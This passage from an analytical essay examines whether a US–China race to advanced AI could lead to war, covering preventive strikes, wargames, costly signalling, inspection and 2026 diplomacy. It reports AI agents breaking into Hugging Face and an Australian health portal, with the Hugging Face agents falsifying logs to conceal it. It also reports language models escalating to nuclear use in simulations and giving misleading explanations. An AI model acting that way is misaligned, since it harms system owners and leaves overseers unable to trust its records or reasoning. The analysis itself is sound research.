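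Part of the disagreement was about the roughly 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 percent before the war. International inspectors could not verify what had happened to it afterwards. An attacker cannot tell how much time it has gained without knowing how much it has destroyed. This problem would be worse with AI, because a trained model fits on a few hard drives and its owner can keep copies away from the data centre where it was trained.

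### The best time to attack

States made 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks achieved less, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important facilities were. The attacks that caused the most delay came long before the target was close to having a bomb.

The earlier a government attacks a rival's programme, the more likely the attack is to succeed, but the harder it is to justify publicly, because the evidence of a threat is thinner and international law offers less support. In the case of AI, the government would have to choose between bombing a company that had done nothing unusual and waiting until the company's systems were already improving themselves.

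Fuhrmann suggests that some raids also worked because the whole programme depended on a single facility, as in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Iran had at least six that an attacker would probably have had to destroy. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each site, its chance of destroying all six is 53 percent. With a hundred sites, it is about 1 in 38,000. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* mentions hundreds of AI-related targets in each country, for which the chance would be lower still. An attacker that wanted only a delay might target just the few largest data centres or the supply of advanced chips, which are more like the single reactors that Israel bombed.

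### Targets with nuclear weapons

Deterrence has not stopped governments from thinking about attacks on nuclear-armed rivals. Some American officials called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Soviet leaders seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after China's first test. In both cases the state with the larger arsenal held back. In Fuhrmann's account, the only attack on a nuclear-armed country's facilities was Iraq's failed missile attack on Dimona, during a war.

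This is encouraging, but two cases of restraint are weak evidence. If the chance of an attack had been 50% in each case, there would still have been a 25% chance that neither led to one. The South Asian plans also came closer to war than the absence of an attack suggests. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Kahuta and called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks a strike would possibly, or even likely, have led to war between India and Pakistan.

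A contest between the United States and China would differ from most of these cases in two ways, one favouring restraint and the other favouring attack. Either country could destroy the other's cities, whereas Iraq in 1981 could do little to Israel, and this is a strong reason to expect more restraint. But no attacker has yet believed that its rival's programme would make nuclear deterrence itself useless, and a government that did believe this would have more to fear from waiting than usual. Burdette and Demelash judge that a war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms, which fits the record of nuclear powers so far, but that record offers no precedent for how a government with this belief would choose.

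A state that is behind in AI may also be able to steal its rival's models or methods, an option Israel did not have with Osirak. Theft would improve the state's position more than a bombing raid would, at much less risk. The harder theft becomes, the more the state's remaining options resemble Israel's.

### Do arms races lead to war?

An AI race could also make war more likely by making the rivals' other disputes more dangerous, even if neither state attacked the other's programme. Political scientists have argued for nearly fifty years about whether arms races have this effect. Michael Wallace, in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars (82 percent), compared with 3 of the other 71 (4 percent).

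Critics soon found problems with Wallace's method. He split large wars into pairs of countries, so the two world wars entered his data many times. If three allies fight three enemies, one war becomes nine cases, and all nine have largely the same causes. He also measured arms races by multiplying the two countries' rates of military growth, so a very fast build-up by one side could count as a race. Paul Diehl's *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983) combined the pairs and required both sides to be building up. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up then became wars, and 10 of the 13 wars in Diehl's data occurred without a mutual build-up beforehand.

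Susan Sample returned to the question in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) and found that mutual build-ups did make war more likely, even after she addressed several of the criticisms. Her later work found that this held for major powers before the Second World War but not after it. Nuclear weapons are an obvious possible reason, although major powers have fought so few wars with each other since 1945 that any pattern would be hard to detect.

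A further problem is that all of this research began with disputes, so it could not count any that racing prevented. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and 100 do not. The racers have 20 disputes and 5 wars, and the others have 50 disputes and 5 wars. A quarter of the racers' disputes become wars, compared with a tenth of the others', so racing looks two and a half times as dangerous. Yet both groups have the same number of wars, and the racers' rate is higher only because racing prevented 30 disputes.

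Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this by first identifying arms races among rivals between 1816 and 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. They still found that races made both disputes and wars more likely. This is the best statistical evidence that races are dangerous, but it cannot show that the weapons caused the wars, since countries that expect to fight have a good reason to arm.

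These results apply only loosely to AI. The data cover military spending and the size of armed forces, but private companies pay for most AI development and sell much of what they build. The data also do not distinguish a race that leaves two rivals level from one in which one of them suddenly pulls ahead, and that distinction matters most in the bargaining model.

### Crisis games about AGI

No government has yet faced a decision about a rival's AGI project, so researchers have asked people to role-play one in crisis games. These games can show which options experienced people think of and which arguments persuade them. If the organisers randomly assign players different information, the games can also show whether that information changed their choices. They cannot show how likely a war is, because the organisers decide what is possible in the game and the players don't face real consequences.

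RAND has run the largest recent series of games, "Day After AGI". Girven, who works on it, reports 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, which works out to about 13 players a session. The players act as senior advisers to an American president and recommend a response to a crisis. Girven says the games are meant to help people prepare and are not predictions.

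*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six sessions. In the scenario "Two Moonshots", players first learn from American intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims that it has already reached AGI and asks for government support on that basis. Players had to judge whether either technical claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage.

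Their answer to that question shaped what they recommended. Players who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, taken so quickly that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that would speed up American AI but weaken crisis stability with China. Players who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were open to giving up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

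The bargaining model would predict this, since people who believe in a first-mover advantage expect a large and sudden shift in power. But RAND did not assign the beliefs at random. People who already favoured a hard line towards China may have found the idea of a first-mover advantage more convincing, in which case the belief did not cause the recommendation. The players also learned of the Chinese programme from an intelligence report, and their job was to advise Washington. The sessions are therefore better evidence of how American officials might argue than of how a crisis would unfold.

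In another scenario, "Robot Insurgency", rogue AI agents launch a worldwide cyberattack. In a report on four sessions, also called *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found that players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system that nobody controlled. A player who wrongly blamed China could recommend retaliating against a government that was itself under attack.

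### Forty-three races to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising covers a longer period and has players represent China. Teams play governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, and compete to develop AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

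In the games, an American and a Chinese bloc often formed. When one was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its system. These preventive attacks came from the losing side, as Katzke and Futerman would expect. Fighting over Taiwan sometimes broke out earlier and disrupted the chip supply, which slowed AI development without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

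In the games, several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so no single team dominated. Stealing models or the secrets behind them was among the most common moves in all the games. Widespread theft would help explain why the teams finished close together, and it supports the suspicion that a state would try to copy a rival's work before trying to bomb it.

Players did reach agreements to slow down and focus on safety, usually after governments intervened, but deception was common and trust was hard to maintain. Over the four years, the facilitators grew more worried that fear about AI would lead directly to war. They also came to think that a good outcome would often require an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic states. Such an agreement resembles Delaney's proposal to make a promise of restraint credible, and it faces the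 same commitment problem.

The evidence for all this comes from the recollections of the three people who ran the most games. An outside expert questioned them in a structured way, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report how many games ended in an attack, so "often" could mean a third of them or nearly all. The game's designers also built it around a race and wanted it to make players aware of catastrophic risks. Players who know this may expect a dramatic ending and help to bring one about.

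### A randomised test

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more careful experiment on a narrower question. In early 2023 the think tank recruited 29 people with at least ten years of experience in national security and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups advised the fictional Green State in a dispute with a rival, Purple State, over the territory of a Green ally. Both states had secure nuclear arsenals. One group knew how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and decision-making, while the other knew only that Purple had such AI systems.

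Each game moved over three rounds from a diplomatic crisis to a limited attack on the ally, and then to widespread conventional strikes that hit Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases. The organisers had scripted Purple's moves, so Purple escalated whatever the players did.

CSIS found that knowing Purple's capabilities had no observable effect on players' overall strategy. Players who knew them and players who did not both combined diplomacy with economic, military and other measures, and the two groups gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. The groups did differ in style within the first round. Informed players chose the mildest kind of action ten times, compared with four times for uninformed players. Uninformed players preferred moderate moves that would test how Purple reacted. Such moves made up 60 percent of their choices, compared with 36 percent for informed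 players.

The two groups differed more in the last round. The informed group chose limited strikes, while the uninformed group chose a more aggressive conventional response, arguing that it would end the fighting sooner. Ignorance of a rival's AI may therefore have little effect while a crisis is still diplomatic, but a much larger effect once people are dying.

Neither result is strong. If 30 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other would really have favoured a forceful option, a comparison between groups of 14 and 15 people would still miss that difference more often than not. The lack of an effect in the early rounds is therefore poor evidence that none exists. The positive result could be due to chance, since CSIS reports at least six comparisons. If each had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, there would be about one chance in four of getting at least one.

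The experiment also varied only what players knew about the rival's AI, not how advanced it was. CSIS takes its findings as evidence against the view that AI makes escalation more likely, but the design doesn't support so broad a conclusion. The AI was military software for analysing data and advising commanders, so the players never had to consider a rival on the verge of superintelligence.

### Language models as heads of state

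Researchers can run many more games if AI systems replace human players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models act as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one and notified only the side whose action had changed.

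At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks whose effects Payne could follow, only a quarter led the opponent to de-escalate. No model ever chose any of the eight available actions that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. All-out nuclear war happened in three games. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation that the accident rule then raised to the maximum.

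GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. In games with no stated time limit, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. A government that expected a rival to complete a superintelligence by a certain date would also face a deadline, so this result seems to support the argument about preventive attack.

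Payne used different scenarios for the games with and without deadlines, which weakens the comparison, and he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. A strike on the final turn is also especially attractive in a game because the opponent has no next turn in which to retaliate, whereas real leaders would have to face the aftermath.

Some scenarios involved a rising power and a declining one. Payne reports that the language models reasoned about closing windows of opportunity in every such game, and counts this as support for theories of power shifts. But the models had been told that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this in one explanation as its reason for acting. The rising power behaved aggressively in these games, whereas in the bargaining model it is the side that would rather wait. The scenarios seem to have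 given both sides a reason to hurry, so they are a poor test of whether a power shift alone would give both sides such a reason.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the situation. In a scenario about defending an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Claude and Gemini, given the same scenario, reached threats of strategic nuclear attack in a 16-turn game. When language models from the same year differ this much, neither can represent Chinese or American leaders without evidence that it reasons as they would. Payne agrees that such simulations are useful only after researchers have calibrated them against human behaviour. He cites work by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

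A model's explanations also don't reliably account for its choices. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reports an earlier simulation in which a version of GPT-4 without training on human preferences launched a full nuclear attack and produced the explanation, "I just want to have peace in the world." Later models write far more plausible explanations, which a tired official might find persuasive. Payne notes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring how AI could support decisions in a crisis. If they consult systems like these, the advice could become much more warlike just because someone mentioned a deadline in the question.

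## Whether rivals can read each other's intentions

A government deciding how to respond to a rival's AI programme has to judge what the rival wants. An offer of restraint may calm a rival that only wants to be safe, but it may embolden one that wants to dominate. This judgement is harder with AI than it was with missiles, because the same AI system can have commercial, defensive and offensive uses.

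### Fear or ambition

The security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950, arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and the second state responds in kind. This can happen even if neither state wants a war. Each arms because it cannot tell whether the other is arming for defence, and each then treats the other's reaction as a sign of hostility.

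Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), contrasted the spiral model of conflict with the deterrence model. In the spiral model, the danger comes from fear. Firmness confirms a nervous rival's suspicions and leads it to arm further, so concessions work better. The deterrence model assumes an ambitious aggressor, which takes concessions as a sign of weakness and demands more. Writers usually illustrate the spiral with Europe before 1914, and the failure of concessions with Britain's dealings with Hitler in 1938.

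Jervis thought each model fitted some rivalries. But a frightened state and an ambitious one may both build weapons, so the same evidence supports either model. He also thought leaders tend to assume that others can see their peaceful intentions. A leader who assumes this will take a rival's build-up as a sign of hostile intent, since the rival supposedly has nothing to fear.

In a hypothetical example, a government that chooses between firmness and restraint would suffer these losses:

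| | Rival only wants security | Rival is an aggressor |
|---|---|---|
| **Firmness** | 10 | 5 |
| **Restraint** | 0 | 30 |

If the government thinks the two kinds of rival are equally likely, its average loss is 7.5 from firmness and 15 from restraint. Restraint is better only if the government is more than about 71 percent sure that the rival just wants security. Two governments that just want security, but are each only 50 percent sure that the other does, will therefore both be firm and give each other new grounds for suspicion.

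### When the dilemma is worst

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones.

| | Offence and defence look alike | States can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | Doubly dangerous, because even peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may still pay |
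| **Defence has the advantage** | The dilemma remains, but a state can protect itself without threatening others much | Doubly safe |

A rival's intentions are usually hard to infer from its general-purpose AI. A data centre that trains a commercial assistant looks much like one that is automating AI research. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own networks or break into someone else's. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), people across industry and government regarded Anthropic's Mythos model as an unprecedented cyberweapon, although a defender could use the same ability to find the flaws first.

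AI's row depends on the kind of attack. Survivable nuclear forces work like a defensive advantage, because an attacker cannot protect its own cities from retaliation. In cyber operations, whoever gets a new model first may have the advantage. The dilemma could therefore be severe in cyber operations even while both countries found full-scale war unattractive.

Some scholars doubt that states can ever tell whether a weapon favours attack or defence, because attackers and defenders can use most of the same weapons. The political scientist Charles Glaser replies that we should compare how well attacks succeed when both sides have a weapon with how well they succeed when neither does. By that standard, an AI model that finds software flaws would favour defence if two countries were harder to hack when both had it than when neither did. This could well be true in the long run, since a repaired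 flaw stays repaired, but a lead of a few months could still favour the attacker in the short run.

### Why states hide what they know

Fearon's other explanation for war, besides the commitment problem, is private information. In his $100 example, each player had an even chance of winning and lost $20 by fighting. Suppose player A does not know whether war would cost player B $20 or $5. War is worth $30 to B in the first case and $45 in the second.

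A can offer $45, which B will accept whichever type it is, and keep $55. Or A can offer $30. It then keeps $70 if B accepts, but if B is the tougher type, the result is a war worth $30 to A. A does better with the lower offer as long as it thinks the chance of a tough B is below 37.5 percent. War then happens some of the time, even though both players are rational and would have preferred a deal.

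A tough B would like to prove its toughness and get the extra $15. But a weak B wants the extra $15 too and would make the same claims, so A has no reason to believe either. Proving an advantage can also reduce it. A government that demonstrated how it could shut down a rival's power grid would show the rival which flaws to repair. Similarly, the owner of an unreleased AI model gains respect by revealing it but loses the element of surprise.

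States can also misrepresent their aims. A government that planned to dominate its rival would describe its AI programme as defensive, just as a peaceful government would.

### Gestures that reassure

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) explains how a peaceful state can convince others that it is peaceful. A gesture reassures only if an aggressor would not make it, so an aggressor must stand to lose more by making the gesture than it could gain by being trusted. Political scientists call such a gesture a costly signal.

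Suppose a state wants its rival to show restraint. That restraint is worth 10 to a state that only wants security and 30 to an aggressor, which could exploit it. The state has three possible gestures:

| Gesture | Cost to a security seeker | Cost to an aggressor | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech about peaceful aims | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Delaying the release of a new model | 4 | 8 | Both |
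| Giving up the data centres needed for a bid for dominance | 6 | 40 | Only the security seeker |

The last gesture works because only an aggressor needs the data centres for its plan. Signals are rarely this clear in practice. If 80 percent of security seekers and 20 percent of aggressors would make a gesture, a rival that started with even odds should be 80 percent sure after seeing it that the state only wants security, which is enough for restraint under the figures in the earlier example. If 60 percent of aggressors would also make it, the rival should be only 57 percent sure and would stay firm.

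Kydd applied this account to the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan, agreed to larger cuts than the United States in the 1987 missile treaty, and announced in 1988 that he would reduce the Soviet army by half a million men. A leader who planned to attack Western Europe would have been very unlikely to do all this, and Western governments gradually came to trust Gorbachev.

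Gorbachev could make these gestures partly because the Soviet Union kept its nuclear weapons. A state also has to consider that its rival may turn out to be the aggressor, so the best signal is a sacrifice large enough to be believable but small enough that the sender can still defend itself. With AI, this may leave few options. A developer that delays a release gives up little if it keeps using the model internally, and a state can restart an idle data centre within days. Permanently giving up computing power would be much more convincing, but if a small lead in AI can grow quickly, it could also leave the state unable to defend itself.

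### Why inspection is hard

Inspections could replace guesses about intentions with evidence about behaviour. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom agree to them. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it helps a rival to attack. When no level of monitoring meets both requirements, arms control fails even if both sides would be better off with it. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. They calculate that these races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

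Suppose a state would gain 40 by breaking an agreement unnoticed and lose 60 if inspectors caught it. It will comply if the chance of detection is above 40 percent. The agreement is worth 15 to the state, but inspections expose its secrets, so that value falls by 3 for every 10-point increase in the chance of detection. The state will then accept inspections with up to a 50 percent chance of detection, and an agreement is possible. If the value falls by 5 instead, the state will accept at most a 30 percent chance of detection, which is too low to stop it from cheating.

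AI seems likely to be hard to inspect safely. An inspector who examines a nuclear warhead may learn something about its design, but an inspector with full access to an AI model could copy its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and leave with a working model.

| What inspectors see | What they could confirm | What they might expose |
|---|---|---|
| A site's power use | Roughly how much computing it does | Which sites matter most to a saboteur |
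| The number and type of chips | The most computing the site could do | The country's total capacity and its shortages |
| Records of training runs | Whether a run stayed within an agreed limit | Research methods |
| The model and its weights | What the system can do | The system itself |

The safer inspections, near the top of the table, reveal the least about capability. Inspectors who only counted chips could have missed Anthropic's recent acceleration. A list of data centres would also help a government plan an attack. Supporters of MAIM would accept that exposure, but a government that feared a preventive attack would not.

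### The case that AI limits could be verified

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be distinct from civilian AI and separate from the economy. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspectors would then need less access and expose fewer secrets. But both expectations are doubtful while companies use the same chips for research and commercial services.

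Two other parts of their argument are stronger. They think only a few rich states that control data centres, laboratories and chip plants could build superintelligence, so inspectors would have few places to watch. They also regard the race as an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. If so, inspections only have to show each state that the other is holding back. They do not have to make restraint attractive to a state that wants to cheat.

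How much inspection an agreement needs depends on what it limits. Inspectors could check a ban on training runs above a very large size mostly from power use and chip counts, which reveal little about a laboratory's research. The size limit would need regular revision as algorithms improved. Advocates of deterrence most want to stop the use of AI to automate AI research. A ban on that would require inspectors to know what a laboratory's chips were doing from day to day, which they could hardly find out without seeing its research.

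### A call to slow down, read from Beijing

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development of the most advanced AI. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei also urged the United States and its partners to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", which would give them "breathing room" to slow down. China's Foreign Ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupted global governance of AI.

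Amodei's reasoning is coherent, because a developer that is far ahead can take more care without losing its lead, much as the leader in the moratorium model may pause while its rival races. But an American government that planned to dominate China would also want a large lead and a slower rival, so by Kydd's standard the proposal could not reassure Beijing, however sincere Amodei was. Chinese officials could also read his 2024 essay, which urged democracies to seek military superiority through AI.

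Chinese statements have the same weakness. Xi Jinping warned in June of a "loss of control" of AI, and a month later he called on countries to keep the technology under human control. He may well have been sincere, but an ambitious government that was behind in AI would also benefit if such warnings made the leading country more cautious.

Amodei does not speak for the US government, and President Trump took a very different position. He called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Chinese officials see calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance, a view that Trump's words would not have changed.

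Earlier American proposals had met similar suspicion. The Xi and Biden governments discussed the dangers of AI in California in 2023, and officials met in Switzerland the following year. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials "naturally" view American proposals to limit a capability as a trap.

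Asia Times (2026) reports that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Observers can therefore read an American offer as either a trick or a sign of weakness. People who hold the deterrence model worry about the second reading because it could encourage China to race harder.

### What the two governments have agreed

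Alarm about Mythos helped restart talks. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry said the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls, the subject that had diverted the talks in Switzerland.

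Later that week, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese text uses "AI". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

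On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared testing methods could make the two governments less likely to reach different conclusions about the same model, but only if both can examine it.

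Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

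The clearest result was the two presidents' agreement, as Bessent described it afterwards, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the agreement appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

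Monitoring would be very difficult because nobody outside an armed force can see whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents, so keeping the promise would mean giving up some of that speed. But the military could break the promise in secret without penalty, so the promise is not a costly signal.

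Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would begin. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China. He and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, about four weeks before their trade truce expires, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

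Beijing probably learned more about American intentions from the chip restrictions than from the promises, because the restrictions cost American companies sales. Under the deterrence model, the restrictions deny a possible aggressor the means to catch up. Under the spiral model, they confirm China's fear that Washington wants to hold it down, which pushes China to build an industry Washington cannot influence. Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own. That fits the spiral model, but it would also fit an ambitious China that had always planned to become independent.

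Some forms of cooperation need much less trust. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other does. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that the two governments could share cybersecurity practices and work together against misuse by terrorists. These measures would reduce the danger of accidents but do little to show either government what the other planned to do with a decisive lead.

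### Attacks that nobody ordered

In 2026 AI agents began to break into computer systems without any government's decision, which challenges the assumption made so far that a hostile act reveals something about the government behind it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes two cases. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

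The Australian breach happened in June, but the news broke in September, on the second day of Xi's visit to Washington. The Straits Times' opinion article *US v China* (2026) observes that the breach raised the prospect of hostile actions taken without any political decision. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an American plot. If the portal had belonged to the Chinese government, Beijing would have known that an American system had broken in and would have heard Washington deny any involvement, as Washington would also have done after a deliberate operation. The falsified logs at Hugging Face would have made matters worse, since investigators normally treat a cover-up as evidence that someone planned the break-in.

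A state could also mistake a deliberate attack for an accident, because the attacker could disguise it as one. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky model a defender that may face several attackers and sees only unreliable evidence of who attacked. The defender wants to punish only the guilty party. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, it attracts more of the suspicion. The others are then less likely to suffer retaliation, so they become more aggressive too.

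Stray AI agents could have the same effect. Suppose a government retaliates for a cyberattack only if it is more than 60 percent sure who was responsible. In a typical year it detects 20 similar attacks, 16 by a rival state and 4 by criminals, so it is 80 percent sure that the rival was behind any one of them, and it retaliates. If stray agents cause another 16 similar attacks, the rival is responsible for only 44 percent of the total, and the government stops retaliating. The rival could now increase its attacks from 16 to 30 a year without raising its share above 60 percent.

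Better investigation does not always solve this. Baliga and colleagues find that reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but that seeking too much certainty can weaken it. Suppose a new forensic method proves the rival's guilt in half of the original 20 cases and leaves the government only 60 percent sure in the rest. The government retaliates only in the 10 proven cases instead of all 20, so the rival goes unpunished for 6 of its 16 attacks. Detecting more attacks can also backfire if their source is hard to identify.

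An incident channel could help by removing accidents from the suspicious cases. If the countries responsible reported 12 of the 16 accidents and the government believed them, 24 unexplained attacks would remain. The rival would be behind two thirds of these, enough for the government to resume retaliation. The government would also be less likely to blame a rival wrongly, as some players did in RAND's exercise on a rogue-AI cyberattack.

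Reports that a break-in was accidental help only if the victim's government believes them, and a state that had attacked deliberately would also call it an accident. A report is more convincing if it arrives before the victim notices the break-in, since a deliberate attacker would rather stay hidden. Shutting down the system responsible or handing over its records would also be hard for an attacker to imitate. But the records might show how capable an unreleased model was, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

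Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to use the channel, each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and probably appoint technical staff to do it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would keep the channel manageable, but it might exclude a breach like the one in Australia, which did no obvious damage but could still look like espionage.

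Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the presidents' agreement will produce "a channel rather than a process". In an incident, officials on both sides would have to establish within hours what an AI agent had done and whether anyone had told it to. Engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic might not know, and a Chinese official would have to decide whether to believe that.

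## What a fuller model would have to contain

Each family of models in the earlier sections covers only part of a crisis over AI. In the table below, "shared catastrophe" means a disaster that harms both sides without a war, such as losing control of an AI system.

| Family of models | Changing capability | Hidden capability | Uncertain intentions | Option to attack | Shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
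| Power shift | Yes | Only in Debs and Monteiro | No | Yes | No |
| First strike | No | No | Partly, since each side guesses whether the other will strike | Yes | No |
| Arms race | Yes | No | No | In some | No |
| AI race | Mostly as one event, when somebody gets AGI | Only in Armstrong and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Sabotage | Only in Root's later games | Discussed but not modelled | No | Yes | Only in Root's last game |

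Most power-shift models assume that the declining state knows exactly how far its chances will fall. First-strike models hold both arsenals fixed, so they cannot represent a lead that grows during the crisis. Arms-race models measure a build-up by counting weapons. Models of the AI race leave out war. Root's games include sabotage but not doubt about what a rival wants.

The column on intentions has the fewest entries. Kydd's work on trust deals with intentions, but separately from sudden changes in capability. A government facing a rival's AI programme would have to judge both at once.

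### Breakthroughs and their effect on power

In the bargaining model's main example, war followed when the declining state knew that its chance of winning would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 in the next period. Nobody could predict the timing of an AI breakthrough so precisely, so a modeller can instead give the breakthrough a fixed chance of happening in each period.

If the chance of a breakthrough is 10 percent per period, the rising state can keep the peace by giving up 86 percent of each period's prize until the breakthrough comes. Above about 14 percent, the same threshold as for a suspected secret project, even giving up the whole prize would not prevent war. At 10 percent, however, the chance of a breakthrough within ten periods is 65 percent, so the other state could keep choosing peace while expecting to lose most of its power eventually. If AI progress raised the chance from year to year,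 war would come in the first year that it passed 14 percent.

Tan lets the value of AGI vary randomly over time and notes that sudden jumps would not change the results, which depend only on the value at deployment. A model of preventive attack cannot ignore such jumps, because the attacker reacts to what it expects to happen next.

The model also needs a separate probability that a breakthrough in AI would change the military balance. If the declining state puts that probability at 50 percent, it will tolerate up to about a 28 percent chance of a breakthrough per period, instead of 14 percent. Tests of AI models provide evidence about the chance of a breakthrough but little about its military effect.

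Abraham and colleagues combine the gains from developing AI with the gains from adopting it, and suggest that later models separate them. They cite evidence that the United States may care more about having the best AI models and China more about putting AI to use. If so, the two governments could agree on whose AI models were better while each believed it was gaining power.

Horowitz argues that people often misjudge new technology, so the model needs two versions of this link: AI's military value as leaders perceive it, which determines whether they attack, and its real value, which determines what happens afterwards.

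### What a state sees and what it infers

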